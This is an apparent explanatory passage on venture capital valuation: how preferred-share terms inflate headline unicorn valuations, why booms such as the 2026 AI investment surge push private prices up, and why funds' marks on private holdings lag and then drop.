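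Across the 135 real companies, headline valuations were above the model's values by an average of 48% and a median of 37%, and 14 were more than 100% above. A headline valuation that is 48% too high would have to fall by about a third to match the model's value. On average, the newest share price was 56% above the model's value for a common share.

Under the model, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and so lost their unicorn status. Many of them had only just passed that threshold, so a small reduction was enough to put them below it. The median headline valuation was $1.5 billion, and the median model value was about $1 billion.

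These figures changed slightly between versions of the paper. The first version covered 116 unicorns, with an average gap of 51% and 53 companies losing their unicorn status, according to Lynch (2017). By October 2017, Gornall and Strebulaev had expanded the sample to 135 and found an average gap of 50%, with 15 companies having gaps above 100%. The 48% and the 14 companies come from the published version.

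The terms varied widely. At 75 companies, the newest investors had at least one major protection, such as seniority over everyone else or an IPO ratchet. Uber's newest investors had few special rights, and its headline valuation was only 12% too high. The filings also show that if the median company sold for 75% less than its headline valuation, the newest investors would get all their money back, while each common share would receive 92% less than a share from the newest round.

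### Square's round and its listing

The payments company Square raised $150 million in October 2014 at $15.46 a share. Multiplying that price by 388 million shares and options gave a headline valuation of $6 billion. The new investors had a senior 1x preference, and a ratchet guaranteed them at least $18.56 a share in an IPO, a gain of 20%. The model valued the company at $2.2 billion.

Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, 42% below the price investors had paid in its 2014 round. The listing valued the company at $2.66 billion before the money raised in the offering. The 2014 investors received extra shares worth $93 million, which raised the value of their $150 million investment to about $180 million, a 20% gain.

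The listing supports the model less strongly than it first appears to. The $2.66 billion figure corresponds to about 296 million shares at $9, compared with 388 million in the headline. The larger number includes unissued options, and probably others that employees hadn't yet exercised, so part of the drop comes from counting fewer shares. Comparing prices per share avoids this problem. The model valued a common share at roughly $5, about a third of the $15.46 round price. The $9 listing price was closer to that estimate than to the round price, but still well above the estimate. Square's business and the market could also have changed in the 13 months between the round and the listing.

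The headline price overstated the value of Square employees' options. Many received options around the time of the round to buy shares at $9.11. The headline price of $15.46 suggested a profit of more than $6 a share, but the model valued each option at $2.85. At the $9 listing price, an employee who exercised an option would have lost 11 cents.

### How far to trust the 48%

The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares. If they were too optimistic about growth, the company is worth even less than the model's estimate. The 48% therefore measures the effect of share terms and unissued options, and does not include any mistake investors made about the company's future.

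Volatility is hard to observe in a private company, but it has little effect on the estimated gap. Gornall and Strebulaev tried values from 50% to 110% a year, and the median gap stayed between 33% and 38%. Higher volatility makes investors more likely to need their protections but leaves less money to honor them. Assumptions about the exit matter more. If investors can't block a low-priced listing, the median gap falls from 37% to 27%. If companies always choose the exit that is best for common shareholders, it falls to 23%. These tests change one assumption at a time, so the true gap could be even smaller if several are wrong in the same direction.

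Later exits give the study some support. Among 51 companies that had exited by February 2018, the fifth with the lowest exit values relative to their headline valuations had an average gap of 113%, compared with 43% for the fifth with the highest. But each group contains only about ten companies, and an earlier draft with 44 exits put the figure for the worst group at 79%. Companies may also have offered generous terms because they were already struggling to attract investors.

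Many professional investors appear to know that the headline can exceed the company's value, but some have still treated different shares as equal. In one survey, 91% of venture capitalists said unicorns were overvalued. Scott Kupor, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that his firm accounts for share terms in its own valuations, which makes them lower than those of many rivals. The fund manager John Hancock, however, carried its preferred and common shares in DraftKings, a sports betting company, at the same price, although the preferred shares were worth 35% more under the model.

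Small investors faced a similar problem when the trading site EquityZen offered common shares in Wish, an online shopping company, at a "20.6% discount" to the price recent investors had paid. EquityZen did not clearly state that those investors had bought preferred shares. If someone had bought Wish for $750 million, the preferred shareholders would have got their money back and the common shareholders nothing.

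A more serious weakness is that the model assumes later funding rounds don't move value between groups of shareholders. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (2021), by the same two researchers, addresses this using data on 37,000 rounds at 19,000 companies. It finds that the newest preferred shares are worth 56% more than common shares on average. Later rounds have little effect on the value of most shares but greatly reduce the value of seniority and high preference multiples.

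An investor who is first in line to be paid today may be second after the next round. If a new investor puts $1 billion into the company in the example and is paid first, a sale for $1.5 billion would leave the previous investors with $500 million. The 2020 study therefore probably overstates the gap at companies that granted strong protections and then kept raising money.

### Keeping the headline up with better terms

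A company whose prospects have worsened can offer investors stronger protections instead of a lower price. Suppose the company in the example will sell for either $15 billion or $500 million, and the chance of the higher price drops from one in two to one in three. Its average value falls 31%, from $7.75 billion to about $5.3 billion. New investors won't put in $1 billion on the old terms, because they would get back only $833 million on average.

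The company could sell them 13.3% of its shares instead of 10% for the $1 billion, still with a senior 1x preference, which would lower its headline valuation to $7.5 billion. Or it could keep the $10 billion headline and offer a 2x preference. The investors receive $2 billion in the good outcome and $500 million in the bad one under either deal, so they should be equally happy with both. But journalists would report the first as a 25% fall in valuation and the second as no change.

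The deals differ if the company sells for some other price. In a $5 billion sale, the investors would receive $1 billion under the first deal and $2 billion under the second, and the extra $1 billion would come from the other shareholders. In a $30 billion sale, the other shareholders do better under the 2x deal because the new investors own a smaller percentage. A founder who is confident of a huge success may have an honest reason to choose it. Employees with common shares take on more of the risk of a middling sale, usually without seeing the contract.

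SpaceX made a deal of this kind in August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches. It promised new investors that in a sale they would get twice their money back before anyone else was paid, and sold them shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 the year before. Its headline valuation rose by 36%, while the company's value in Gornall and Strebulaev's model fell by 67%. Gornall and Strebulaev don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since investors may have insisted on protection in a crisis.

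SpaceX later succeeded, so the guarantee did not harm its other shareholders. In November 2011, Better Place, an electric car company, gave its newest investors seniority, accruing dividends and the power to obstruct a low-priced listing. Its headline valuation was 120% too high by the model's estimate, and the company went bankrupt 18 months later.

### Deal terms in 2025 and 2026

Strong protections have become much rarer since the years the study covers. In the third quarter of 2026, 97.5% of deals had a 1x preference and 98.1% had no participation, according to Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026), which covers 162 deals the law firm handled. Cooley's figures a year earlier were 95% and 97%.

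*The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), from another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, shows a similar trend in that firm's deals. The table adds older figures from the firm's *Private Company Financing Trends*.

| Share of deals | 2010 | Jan–Sep 2012 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior preference (Series B and later) | 50% | 39% | 24% | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| Participation (all preferred rounds) | 50% | 34% | 10% | 9% | 5% | 3% |

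Wilson Sonsini attributes the recent decline in these protections to competition for popular companies, which leaves investors with less power to demand them. Terms are much tougher at companies whose share price has fallen. In 2025, new investors got a senior preference in 46% of down rounds and 12% of up rounds.

Each firm's figures depend on its clients. WilmerHale's *2026 Venture Capital Report* (2026) found participation in 11% of the deals the firm handled in 2025 that came after a company's first round, and preferences above 1x in 5%. Both rates are higher than Cooley's but still low.

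None of the three firms reports terms separately for AI companies, but Cooley's figures give a rough upper limit on how many of its AI deals had unusual preferences. AI accounted for 41% of its 162 deals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 66. Only about four of the 162 had anything other than a 1x preference. Even if all four were AI deals, about 94% of the AI deals had the standard preference. The percentage counts deals rather than dollars, so one very large round with unusual terms would barely change it.

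For the largest AI laboratories, even a standard liquidation preference may add little to the headline valuation. Few buyers could afford a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its investors will probably exit through a public listing, where they usually have to convert to common stock and lose the preference. Uber's 12% gap may therefore be a better guide to these companies than the 48% average. If so, investor protections account for only a small part of their valuations, and the rest depends on growth.

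The main uncertainty is whether their investors have IPO ratchets or can veto low-priced listings, since the law firms' figures don't cover these terms. Such terms can have a large effect even at a very valuable company. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that letting Uber's newest investors block a low-priced listing would have reduced their model's estimate of the company's value from about $61 billion to $45 billion, widening the gap between the headline valuation and that estimate from 12% to 52%.

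Smaller AI companies are more likely to be sold, and they raise so much money that even standard preferences are costly for their employees. Suppose a company has raised $870 million, all with a 1x preference, and reached a $5 billion headline valuation. If it later sells for $1 billion, its founders and employees will share at most $130 million.

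## Why booms push private prices up

Share terms explain little of the price investors pay for the largest AI companies, so most of it must come from expected growth. Yet investors tend to pay more for a company with the same prospects in a boom than in a quiet year. Economists have proposed several explanations, most of which imply that someone is overpaying. One implies that boom prices can be reasonable even if they later collapse.

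### Money chasing deals

Venture funds raise much of their money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and usually invest it within three to five years. If the institutions commit twice as much and the number of promising companies stays the same, the funds bid up the prices of those companies.

This is hard to test because money also pours in when companies' prospects improve. In *Money chasing deals?*, Gompers and Lerner (2000) compared venture valuations while holding constant each company's characteristics and the level of listed share prices. They also used inflows to buyout funds, which buy established businesses largely with debt, as a stand-in for inflows to venture funds. Institutions often treat the two as one category of investment, so a surge into buyout funds suggests a greater appetite for private deals in general rather than better prospects for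 start-ups. Venture valuations rose with these inflows too.

*Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) reports that a doubling of the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by 7% to 20%, based on data from more than 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995. The effect was largest in the states with the most venture activity. Changes in valuation also seemed unrelated to whether the companies eventually succeeded, which suggests that the higher prices did not reflect better prospects.

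Money can easily arrive at the wrong time. Institutions judge venture capital by its past returns, which mostly come from investments made seven to ten years earlier. Many also try to keep a fixed percentage of their portfolio in each type of asset, so when listed shares rise, they commit more to venture funds to keep the balance. The adjustment is slow in both directions. After the stock market crash of 1987, many institutions wanted to cut back, but flows into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989, as Gompers and Lerner (2003) describe in *Short-Term America Revisited?*

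Extra money tends to go into bigger rounds because venture investors learn through apprenticeship, so the number of experienced ones grows slowly. A firm with twice the money therefore usually writes larger cheques instead of backing twice as many companies. This favours late-stage companies, which can absorb large sums.

The measured effect of inflows is small compared with the price changes in a boom. In the first half of 2026, investors put money into American AI companies at about 3.4 times the 2025 pace. If the relationship from 1987–95 still held, this would raise prices by 13% to 38%. This estimate is rough because Gompers and Lerner measured commitments to funds, while much of today's money comes from corporations and sovereign wealth funds, but inflows of this size would still not raise a company's valuation from $2 billion to $10 billion.

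Inflows don't always lead to bad investments, either. When venture funding began to grow quickly in the mid-1990s, many experienced investors predicted poor returns, but they were wrong for several years because the spread of the internet had created more good companies to fund. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, whose research Janeway and colleagues summarise, found that companies funded in booms fail more often, but that the survivors are more likely to reach very high stock market values and produce influential patents. The pattern held when the two researchers used the same kind of shift in the supply of money that Gompers and Lerner had used. Some apparent overpaying may therefore be a willingness to back riskier companies.

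### The most optimistic buyer sets the price

Inflows matter more when investors disagree. Suppose ten funds value a company at $2 billion, $3 billion and so on up to $11 billion, and each has $500 million to invest. If the company wants to raise $1 billion, it needs only the two most optimistic funds, so it can sell shares at a valuation of $10 billion, although the average estimate is $6.5 billion. To raise $3 billion, it would need six funds, and the valuation would drop to $6 billion.

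More disagreement raises the price even if the average estimate stays the same. If the ten estimates ran from $0.2 billion to $12.8 billion but still averaged $6.5 billion, the company could raise its $1 billion at $11.4 billion.

In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when short selling is difficult, the price of a listed share reflects the views of the optimists, because pessimists cannot easily act on their opinion. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. This adds to the supply of shares and pulls the price down. Short selling is practically impossible in a private company, because there are hardly any shares to borrow and holders often need the company's permission to sell.

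Internet shares in the late 1990s were a good test. They returned more than 1,000% in the two years to February 2000, then lost those gains by the end of the year. In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found several signs that pessimists had trouble betting against them. Short sellers had borrowed an average of 2.8% of internet companies' shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies, and the borrowing terms were worse. Options prices were another sign. Traders can combine options into a position that pays the same as a share, so the two should cost about the same. But the share was too expensive relative to the options in 36% of the options pairs for internet companies, compared with 24% for other companies.

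Their most useful evidence comes from lock-ups. Founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing. When this period ends, people who may think the price is too high can sell. The date is public from the start, so investors learn nothing new about the business when it arrives. Yet across 305 internet listings, shares fell by about 4% relative to other internet shares in the five days up to the expiry, and they kept drifting down. Before the market crashed, they fell as much as 33% behind over about six months.

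Ofek and Richardson also linked the crash to the record number of lock-ups that expired around early 2000. Internet shares fell 58% in five weeks of March and April 2000. In *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, Schultz (2006) sorted these shares by whether their lock-ups had ended, and the results make the link hard to believe.

| Lock-up status during the crash | Return over the five weeks |
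|---|---|
| Still in force | −61.4% |
| Ending around then | −60.8% |
| Ended more than about three months earlier | −54.1% |

The shares that insiders still couldn't sell fell the most in the crash, which is evidence against new sellers having caused it. Schultz attributes at most 13 percentage points of the 58% fall to expiring lock-ups and about 42 to the decline of the whole market. But he also finds that individual shares fell by roughly 6% to 7% over the six days around their own expiry dates. Keeping sceptics out of the market therefore seems to raise a share's price, although letting them in doesn't explain why a whole sector collapses.

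The effect could be larger in private companies, where the restrictions are tighter and have no fixed end date. But the buyers are mostly professionals who have seen the accounts. A careful fund knows that the winner of an auction has usually made the highest estimate, so it bids less. If all ten funds in the example did this, the price would move back towards $6.5 billion.

Other buyers may knowingly pay more than they think the company is worth. In a model by Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, optimists buy partly because they hope to resell to someone more optimistic. A fund that expects a higher-priced round within a year has a similar reason to accept today's price, and it can correctly predict what the next buyer will pay even if it misjudges the company.

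### Rivals that cannot all win

In a boom, investors usually fund several companies at once that compete for the same customers. Suppose five rivals sell the same kind of AI service in a market that will be worth $100 billion a year in five years, and investors in each company believe it will win 40% of that market. With the exit multiple, dilution and required return from the earlier single-company example, they would value each company at about $84 billion today, or about $420 billion for all five.

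Any one of the five prices could be right, but not all of them, because together they depend on $200 billion in revenue, twice the size of the market. The table shows the outcome if two companies each win 40% of the market and the other three split the rest equally.

| | Share of market in the price | Share it wins | Change in the price it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two winners | 40% | 40% | none |
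| Each of the three others | 40% | 6.7% | −83% |
| All five together | 200% | 100% | −50% |

Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue in *The Big Market Delusion* that this happens repeatedly. A large new market attracts entrepreneurs and investors who are too confident that their own company will beat the rest. Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, thinks these occupations select for overconfidence. "You have to be overconfident to be an entrepreneur," he told the podcast newsletter excessreturnspod in *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, and he said the same of venture capitalists. Investors can make this mistake even when they are right about the technology and the size of the market.

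Their examples are online retail in the 1990s, online advertising and cannabis. Computer disk drives fit too. Venture funds backed 19 disk drive companies in the early 1980s. Although the industry's sales grew from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, the average listed disk drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984. Gompers and Lerner write that in such cases investors seem to value companies "as if they were the sole firm active in a sector". They also count nine internet pet food suppliers funded in the boom of 1998–2000.

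Cases chosen because they ended badly can't show how often crowded markets end badly. Many failures also don't prove that people were deluded, because when nobody knows what customers will want, it can make sense to try many versions and drop most of them. Janeway and colleagues cite studies of 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, for which many companies entered the market and most later disappeared, even though modern venture capital did not yet exist.

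Whether the prices were too high depends on whether investors allowed for those failures. If each of five companies has a 20% chance of winning the whole $100 billion market, each has an expected revenue of $20 billion, and together they have $100 billion. If investors in each company assume a 40% chance, the probabilities add up to 200%, but like the market shares in the table, they can't total more than 100%.

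The sum is harder to do for real AI companies. With the inputs used earlier, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires about $460 billion of yearly revenue in five years. One rival at the same valuation would bring the total to $920 billion, nearly nine times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Nobody knows whether the market will be that large. The sum should also include only companies that compete for the same spending. Adding the companies that build products on AI laboratories' models, or the chip makers that supply the laboratories, would count much of the same money more than once.

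Damodaran thinks AI may well be revolutionary and still disappoint its investors. In Top Traders Unplugged's *We're Not Asking the Right Questions on AI*, he stresses that most of the revenue will have to come from businesses and suggests asking which companies will gain or lose from that spending before paying more for any of them.

### Investors who sell to the company they own

Some buyers have a reason to invest other than the company's future profits. In September 2025 the chip designer Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres using Nvidia's systems. Chip and cloud companies have also bought shares in Anthropic. Critics call such deals circular funding, because part of the money returns to the investor as sales.

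Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for 5% of an AI laboratory, at a headline valuation of $200 billion. The laboratory spends $8 billion of this on the chip maker's products, which cost $2.4 billion to make. The chip maker earns $5.6 billion on those sales, which reduces the net cost of its stake to $4.4 billion. It would break even if the laboratory were worth $88 billion, but a pension fund that paid the same price for its shares would lose more than half its money at that valuation.

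The chip maker also reports $8 billion of sales, which may raise its share price and make further investments easier. If a cloud company invests and then buys the laboratory's models for its own customers, the laboratory's revenue rises too. An outsider who sees both companies growing could mistake the same money for two independent signs of demand.

A chip maker has this reason to overpay for a laboratory's shares only if investing leads to extra chip sales. It gains no extra sales if the laboratory would have bought the same chips with another investor's money, or if chips are so scarce that another customer would have taken them. During a shortage, a supplier that invests is more likely to be doing so for a share of the laboratory's profits, or to keep the laboratory from switching to a competitor later.

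Suppliers have long helped customers pay. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and nobody regards the sales as fake, since the buyers repay the loans from their wages. Funding an AI laboratory is also ordinary supplier finance if the laboratory's customers will eventually pay enough to cover what it buys. The deals are also less worrying if investors who sell nothing to the laboratory put in large sums at the same price. They are more worrying when most of a supplier's sales growth comes from companies it funds, or when a supplier alone sets the price of a round. Outsiders often can't tell how much a supplier's money has raised a price, because the purchase contracts are rarely public.

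### Why a high price can be reasonable

The causes described above can push prices too high. But there is also a serious argument that a boom price can be correct when investors pay it, even if it later collapses.

It starts with how growth compounds. The table uses the earlier company, with $200 million of revenue and the same exit multiple, dilution and required return. It compares investors who are sure about the company's growth with investors who aren't. Both groups expect the same average growth rate.

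| Belief about yearly growth | Average revenue after five years | Price today |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for certain | $2.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 20% or 100%, equally likely | $3.4 billion | $7.2 billion |

Uncertainty alone makes the company worth 64% more, because fast growth would add far more value than slow growth would take away. Five years of 100% growth multiply revenue by 32, while five years of 20% growth multiply it by 2.5.

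Suppose investors then learn that growth will be 60%, the same as their average forecast. Nothing has gone wrong at the company, but the price falls by 39%. If growth turns out to be 20%, the price falls by 86%, and if it's 100%, the price rises by 86%. In every case, $7.2 billion was the right price given what investors could know when they paid it.

Pástor and Veronesi (2006), in *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, built a full valuation model on this idea. They asked how uncertain investors would have had to be about long-run profitability to justify the peak prices on Nasdaq, the American exchange where most internet companies listed. They found that much uncertainty plausible, partly because it would also explain why the shares moved so violently, and concluded that there was not necessarily a bubble.

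The check on volatility matters because one could otherwise defend any price by assuming enough uncertainty. But it isn't decisive, because the model by Hong and colleagues, in which overconfident investors trade a small supply of shares, also predicts high volatility. That model predicts heavy trading too, which uncertainty about profits a decade away doesn't obviously explain. Schultz estimates that before the peak, investors held publicly available internet shares for an average of about seven trading days.

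A later model by Pástor and Veronesi (2009), as described by Janeway and colleagues, explains why a whole sector might rise and fall together. At first the economy uses a new technology only on a small scale. If it fails, few people suffer, and investors can protect themselves by owning other investments. Good results then raise expected profits and share prices. But this success also makes it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and after that a failure would hurt nearly every investment at once. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they demand a higher return and prices fall.

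Investors in the model can't see the fall coming, or they would sell earlier. A boom and bust looks obvious afterwards partly because historians study the technologies that caught on.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this work to AI shares. It concludes that their valuation ratios, such as price to earnings, will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, but it doesn't predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. Shareholders don't have to lose money when a ratio falls if the company grows fast enough to make up for it.

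### How often steep rises end in crashes

Eugene Fama, an economist known for defending the efficiency of markets, has long objected that people call something a bubble only after it bursts. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Greenwood, Shleifer and You responded by searching American industries from 1926 to 2014 for cases in which share prices had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 such cases, and counted one as a crash if prices then fell by 40% or more within two years.

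Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, and crashes were more common after steeper rises. About a fifth of industries crashed after a rise of 50% relative to the market, compared with about four-fifths after a rise of 150%.

These results partly support each side. As the rational account predicts, average returns after the 40 rises were not unusually low, because the industries that kept climbing made up for those that crashed. But crashes were more likely when the rise had come with warning signs such as higher volatility, heavy issues of new shares and an accelerating price. If public information can help predict a crash, some investors were probably ignoring it.

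Forty cases is a small sample, and several come from the same few booms. The cases also cover listed industries, whose shares trade every day. Private AI companies have issued a lot of new shares, but those shares don't trade continuously, so nobody can measure their volatility or the shape of their price rise in the same way.

### Telling a mistake from a bet that failed

Neither a fall in price nor one spectacular success can show on its own whether buyers made a mistake, so the usual approach is to look at many investments. If investors priced the risks correctly, a large group of companies bought in booms should earn roughly the required return once the rare winners are included. The evidence points more towards overpaying. Janeway and colleagues cite research by Kaplan and Schoar showing that more venture funds start in good times and that lower returns follow.

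This test works poorly for a single technology. If AI earns much less than investors hope, hundreds of companies will lose value for the same reason, so their losses will amount to one failed bet. Final returns also take about ten years to arrive.

Evidence from the time of purchase is more useful. On the purely rational account, prices should not move much on events that carry no news about the business, so the falls before lock-up expiries and the effect of buyout-fund money both count against it. A finding that suppliers regularly pay more for AI shares than investors who sell nothing to the AI companies would also count against it.

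The most direct evidence would be the forecasts that funds wrote down when they invested. If a fund gave a company a 5% chance of enormous success and based the price on that, a later loss doesn't show that the fund made a mistake. But if five funds each wrote that a different company would take 40% of the same market, at least three of them were wrong from the start.

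## Why private marks stay still and then drop

A fund that overpays for a private company may not find out for years, because nobody has to set a new price until the company raises money again or exits. The fund still has to report what its stake is worth, usually every quarter. It estimates this value, called a mark, itself and often leaves it at the last round's price long after conditions have changed.

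### How holders set a mark between rounds

American funds follow the accounting standard ASC 820, which defines fair value as the price a holder would get for an asset in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Even a fund that plans to keep its shares for another five years must estimate what they would sell for on that date. For listed shares, it can look up the market price. Private shares usually fall into the standard's lowest category, Level 3, where the estimate depends heavily on the holder's own assumptions.

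Many funds outside the United States use the International Private Equity and Venture Capital Valuation (IPEV) guidelines, which rest on the same idea of fair value. Older editions allowed funds to use the price of a recent round as a valuation method in its own right. Since 2018 the guidelines have called for funds to make a fresh estimate on each reporting date and to use the last round only as a starting point, a process called calibration.

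Suppose a company with $200 million of revenue has just raised money at $10 billion, or 50 times revenue, while similar listed companies trade at 20 times revenue. Its multiple is 2.5 times theirs. Six months later its revenue has grown to $220 million, but the listed companies' multiple has dropped to 14. If the fund keeps the ratio at 2.5, it marks the company at 35 times revenue, or $7.7 billion, down 23%.

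The fund could also argue that the company's prospects have improved compared with its listed peers, and raise the ratio to 3.25, which would return the mark to $10 billion. An auditor may question the change but has no sale to prove it wrong. With this much room for judgement, two holders can honestly report different values for the same company, as Canva and its backers did in 2026.

American companies also hire independent appraisers to value their common shares for tax purposes. Under section 409A of the tax code, employees can owe a 20% penalty on top of income tax if their options let them buy shares for less than the shares were worth on the day of the grant. The tax authorities generally accept the appraiser's figure for up to 12 months unless something important changes. The appraiser allows for the rights that common shares lack and usually applies a further discount because they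 are hard to sell.

Companies tend to want a low appraisal because their employees then pay less to exercise their options. The exercise price of Square's 2014 options, for example, was 41% below what investors paid for preferred shares at around the same time. A fund looking for new clients would rather show a high mark, and neither the appraisal nor the mark is the price of an actual sale.

### A steady fall that looks sudden

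In this example, a company raises money at $10 billion and then loses about 16% of its value each quarter. Its investor keeps the mark at the round's price for four quarters, then has to change it because of a new deal.

| Quarter | What the company is worth | Change | Mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 billion | | $10 billion | |
| 2 | $8.4 billion | −16% | $10 billion | 0% |
| 3 | $7.1 billion | −16% | $10 billion | 0% |
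| 4 | $5.9 billion | −16% | $10 billion | 0% |
| 5 | $5.0 billion | −16% | $5 billion | −50% |

By the fourth quarter the mark was already 68% too high. The company lost less value in the fifth quarter than in any earlier one, but someone who saw only the marks would look for a disaster in that quarter because that is when the mark fell. The marks also make the shares look safe, because they stay flat for most of the period even if the stock market moves.

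The investor may have acted honestly. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by 16% about a private company's value, so the evidence for a cut was weak in the second quarter. The evidence was much stronger by the fourth quarter, but a manager who has defended a $10 billion valuation three times may prefer to wait for a price that nobody can dispute.

### What mutual funds' filings show

Venture funds rarely publish a mark for each company. American mutual funds, which sell their shares to the public, have to list their holdings in regulatory filings, and some own shares in late-stage private companies. For *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues collected the prices that 235 funds reported for 334 private securities from 199 companies between 2010 and 2018. The funds belonged to 43 fund families, each made up of all the funds under one manager, such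 as Fidelity. The researchers matched each security to its exact funding round, so differences in share terms could not explain differences in price.

On average, a fund family left the price of a private security unchanged in 46% of quarters, compared with 0.4% for listed shares. Families took an average of 2.3 quarters to change the valuation of a new purchase from the price they had paid.

Different fund families often reported different prices for the same security on the same date. The standard deviation of their prices averaged 9.6% of the mean price, slightly less than if two funds reported $19 and $22. It was above 24.8% in one case in ten. Funds within a family almost always reported the same price, because a central committee typically sets one price for all of them.

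Airbnb, the home rental company, is an example. Three funds from different fund families held its Series D shares, which had sold for $40.71 in April 2014. That December, Morgan Stanley's fund raised its mark to $50.41, while the Fidelity and Thrivent funds stayed at $40.71. All three raised their marks sharply around the next round, which priced shares at $90.09 in July 2015. The marks diverged over the following year, then matched again at $105 when Airbnb held another round in September 2016.

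The same thing happened across the sample. One quarter before a new round, 90% of marks differed by more than 1% from the price the round would set. In the quarter of the round only 40% did, and a year later 79% did. Funds marked about 60% of older securities at exactly the new round's price, even though their terms were often different. This is the same simplification used to calculate the headline valuation.

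Delayed marks also hide risk. When the stock market moved by 1%, marks moved by only about 0.28% in the same quarter. Once Agarwal and colleagues included the market's moves in the two previous quarters, the total response was about 1.25%. Private shares had seemed to beat the market by 3% a quarter after adjusting for risk, but once they counted the delay, the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

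In the published version of the study, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) tested three explanations for how funds update their marks: the cost of getting information, the fear of lawsuits, and deliberate management of the fund's reported value. They found support only for the first. Fund families with larger private holdings or better access to companies updated more often when there was no public news.

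The study's main limitation is that its sample comes from a boom. Only six of the 96 follow-on rounds were down rounds, and the average price increase was 47%. The study therefore mostly shows that marks lag behind rising prices. They probably lag behind falling prices too, since information is no easier to get in a downturn and managers have less reason to update their marks quickly.

### When investors can leave at the mark

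If investors can cash out at a late mark, those who stay can lose money. Suppose that in the fourth quarter a mutual fund reports $1 billion of assets, including $100 million of shares in the company from the table that are really worth about $59 million. Investors who own half of the fund leave and collect $500 million. The rest are left with assets worth $459 million, a loss of 8%, when an equal split would have cost everyone 4%. If the fund sells listed shares to pay those who leave, private shares also grow from 10% to 20% of its reported assets.

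Each investor therefore has a reason to leave before the others do. Agarwal and colleagues found that investors in funds with large private holdings withdrew more money in response to poor returns when the venture market was also doing badly.

They describe the Firsthand Technology Value Fund, which had nearly 10% of its assets in a solar company called SoloPower and carried that stake at more than four times what it had paid. The fund had raised its mark without a deal to support the increase. In December 2010 SoloPower raised money at the same share price as in its previous round, and the fund cut its mark by more than 70%. In 2011 the fund became a closed-end fund, whose investors sell their shares to one another instead of back to the fund.

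Britain's Woodford Equity fund, which had £3.7 billion of assets, suspended withdrawals in June 2019 because of concerns that it could not sell its illiquid holdings fast enough. It closed later that year, but 18 months after the suspension investors were still waiting for the process to finish.

### Marks while a manager is raising money

Venture funds are safer from such runs because their investors commit money for about ten years and can't withdraw it at the mark. But investors look at the marks when they decide whether to join the manager's next fund. Agarwal and colleagues cite three studies that found that some managers, such as those with weak reputations, adjust the reported value of their funds while raising money.

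In one of the three, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) also found that underperforming managers who inflated their returns were less likely to raise another fund, so clients seem to see through the practice on average. The best managers appeared to report values that were too low. Inflated marks are therefore a problem, but probably mainly among managers who are already struggling.

Sometimes a manager has to turn a private valuation into a cash price. In August 2026 the venture firm Lightspeed was seeking about $600 million for a continuation fund, a new fund that would buy its OpenAI stake and four other holdings from older Lightspeed funds. Lightspeed would manage both the buyer and the sellers, as Dina (2026) explains in *Lightspeed's continuation fund*. The obvious reference point was OpenAI's March round, at $852 billion. Investors who take cash gain at the expense of those in the new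 fund if that valuation is too high, and lose out to them if it is too low. The lead buyer, Coller Capital, is an outside firm with no reason to overpay, which gives some protection against too high a price.

### Prices appear mostly when companies do well

Even accurate prices from new rounds overstate the average gain in value, because successful companies raise money more often. Suppose 100 companies are each worth $1 billion. A year later, 50 are worth $2 billion and 50 are worth $500 million, so their average value has risen by 25%. Forty of the winners hold new rounds, but only five of the losers do, because the others cut costs to avoid raising money at a lower price.

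The 45 companies that raised rounds were valued at $1.83 billion on average, which suggests a gain of 83%. The other 55 keep their old marks of $1 billion each. The marks total $137.5 billion, 10% more than the companies are worth, although every new price was correct and no fund changed a mark without a deal.

John Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, estimated how much this selective pricing matters. In his model, a company's value moves randomly, and the chance of seeing a new price increases with its value. He chose the average return and volatility that best reproduced the funding rounds, listings and failures in the data. Correcting for the selection cut the estimated average return from 698% a year to 59%.

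Korteweg and Sorensen (2010) built a more flexible model, in which the chance of seeing a price can also depend on factors such as the time since the last round. They found higher risk and lower risk-adjusted returns than earlier studies had. Both papers used headline valuations, so neither removes the error of treating all share classes as equally valuable.

The same distortion affects the combined valuation of American unicorns, many of which last raised money years ago.

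### How secondary sales work

Secondary sales can provide some prices between funding rounds. An employee or early investor agrees on a price with a buyer, often found through a broker or a trading platform such as Forge or Hiive. But according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), most start-ups require board approval for sales of common shares. They often also have a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares at the agreed price instead. Limits on preferred shares vary more, but are much more common at companies worth over $10 billion.

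A right of first refusal discourages outsiders from bidding. If a buyer spends weeks studying a company and finds a bargain, the holders of the right, who know the company better, can buy the shares instead. So the buyer is more likely to end up with the shares when the price is too high.

Many buyers go through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools their money to invest in one company. They own part of the SPV, not the company's shares. Some SPVs don't own shares either and instead have a contract with an authorised holder, an arrangement Axios calls "nearly impossible for issuers to police".

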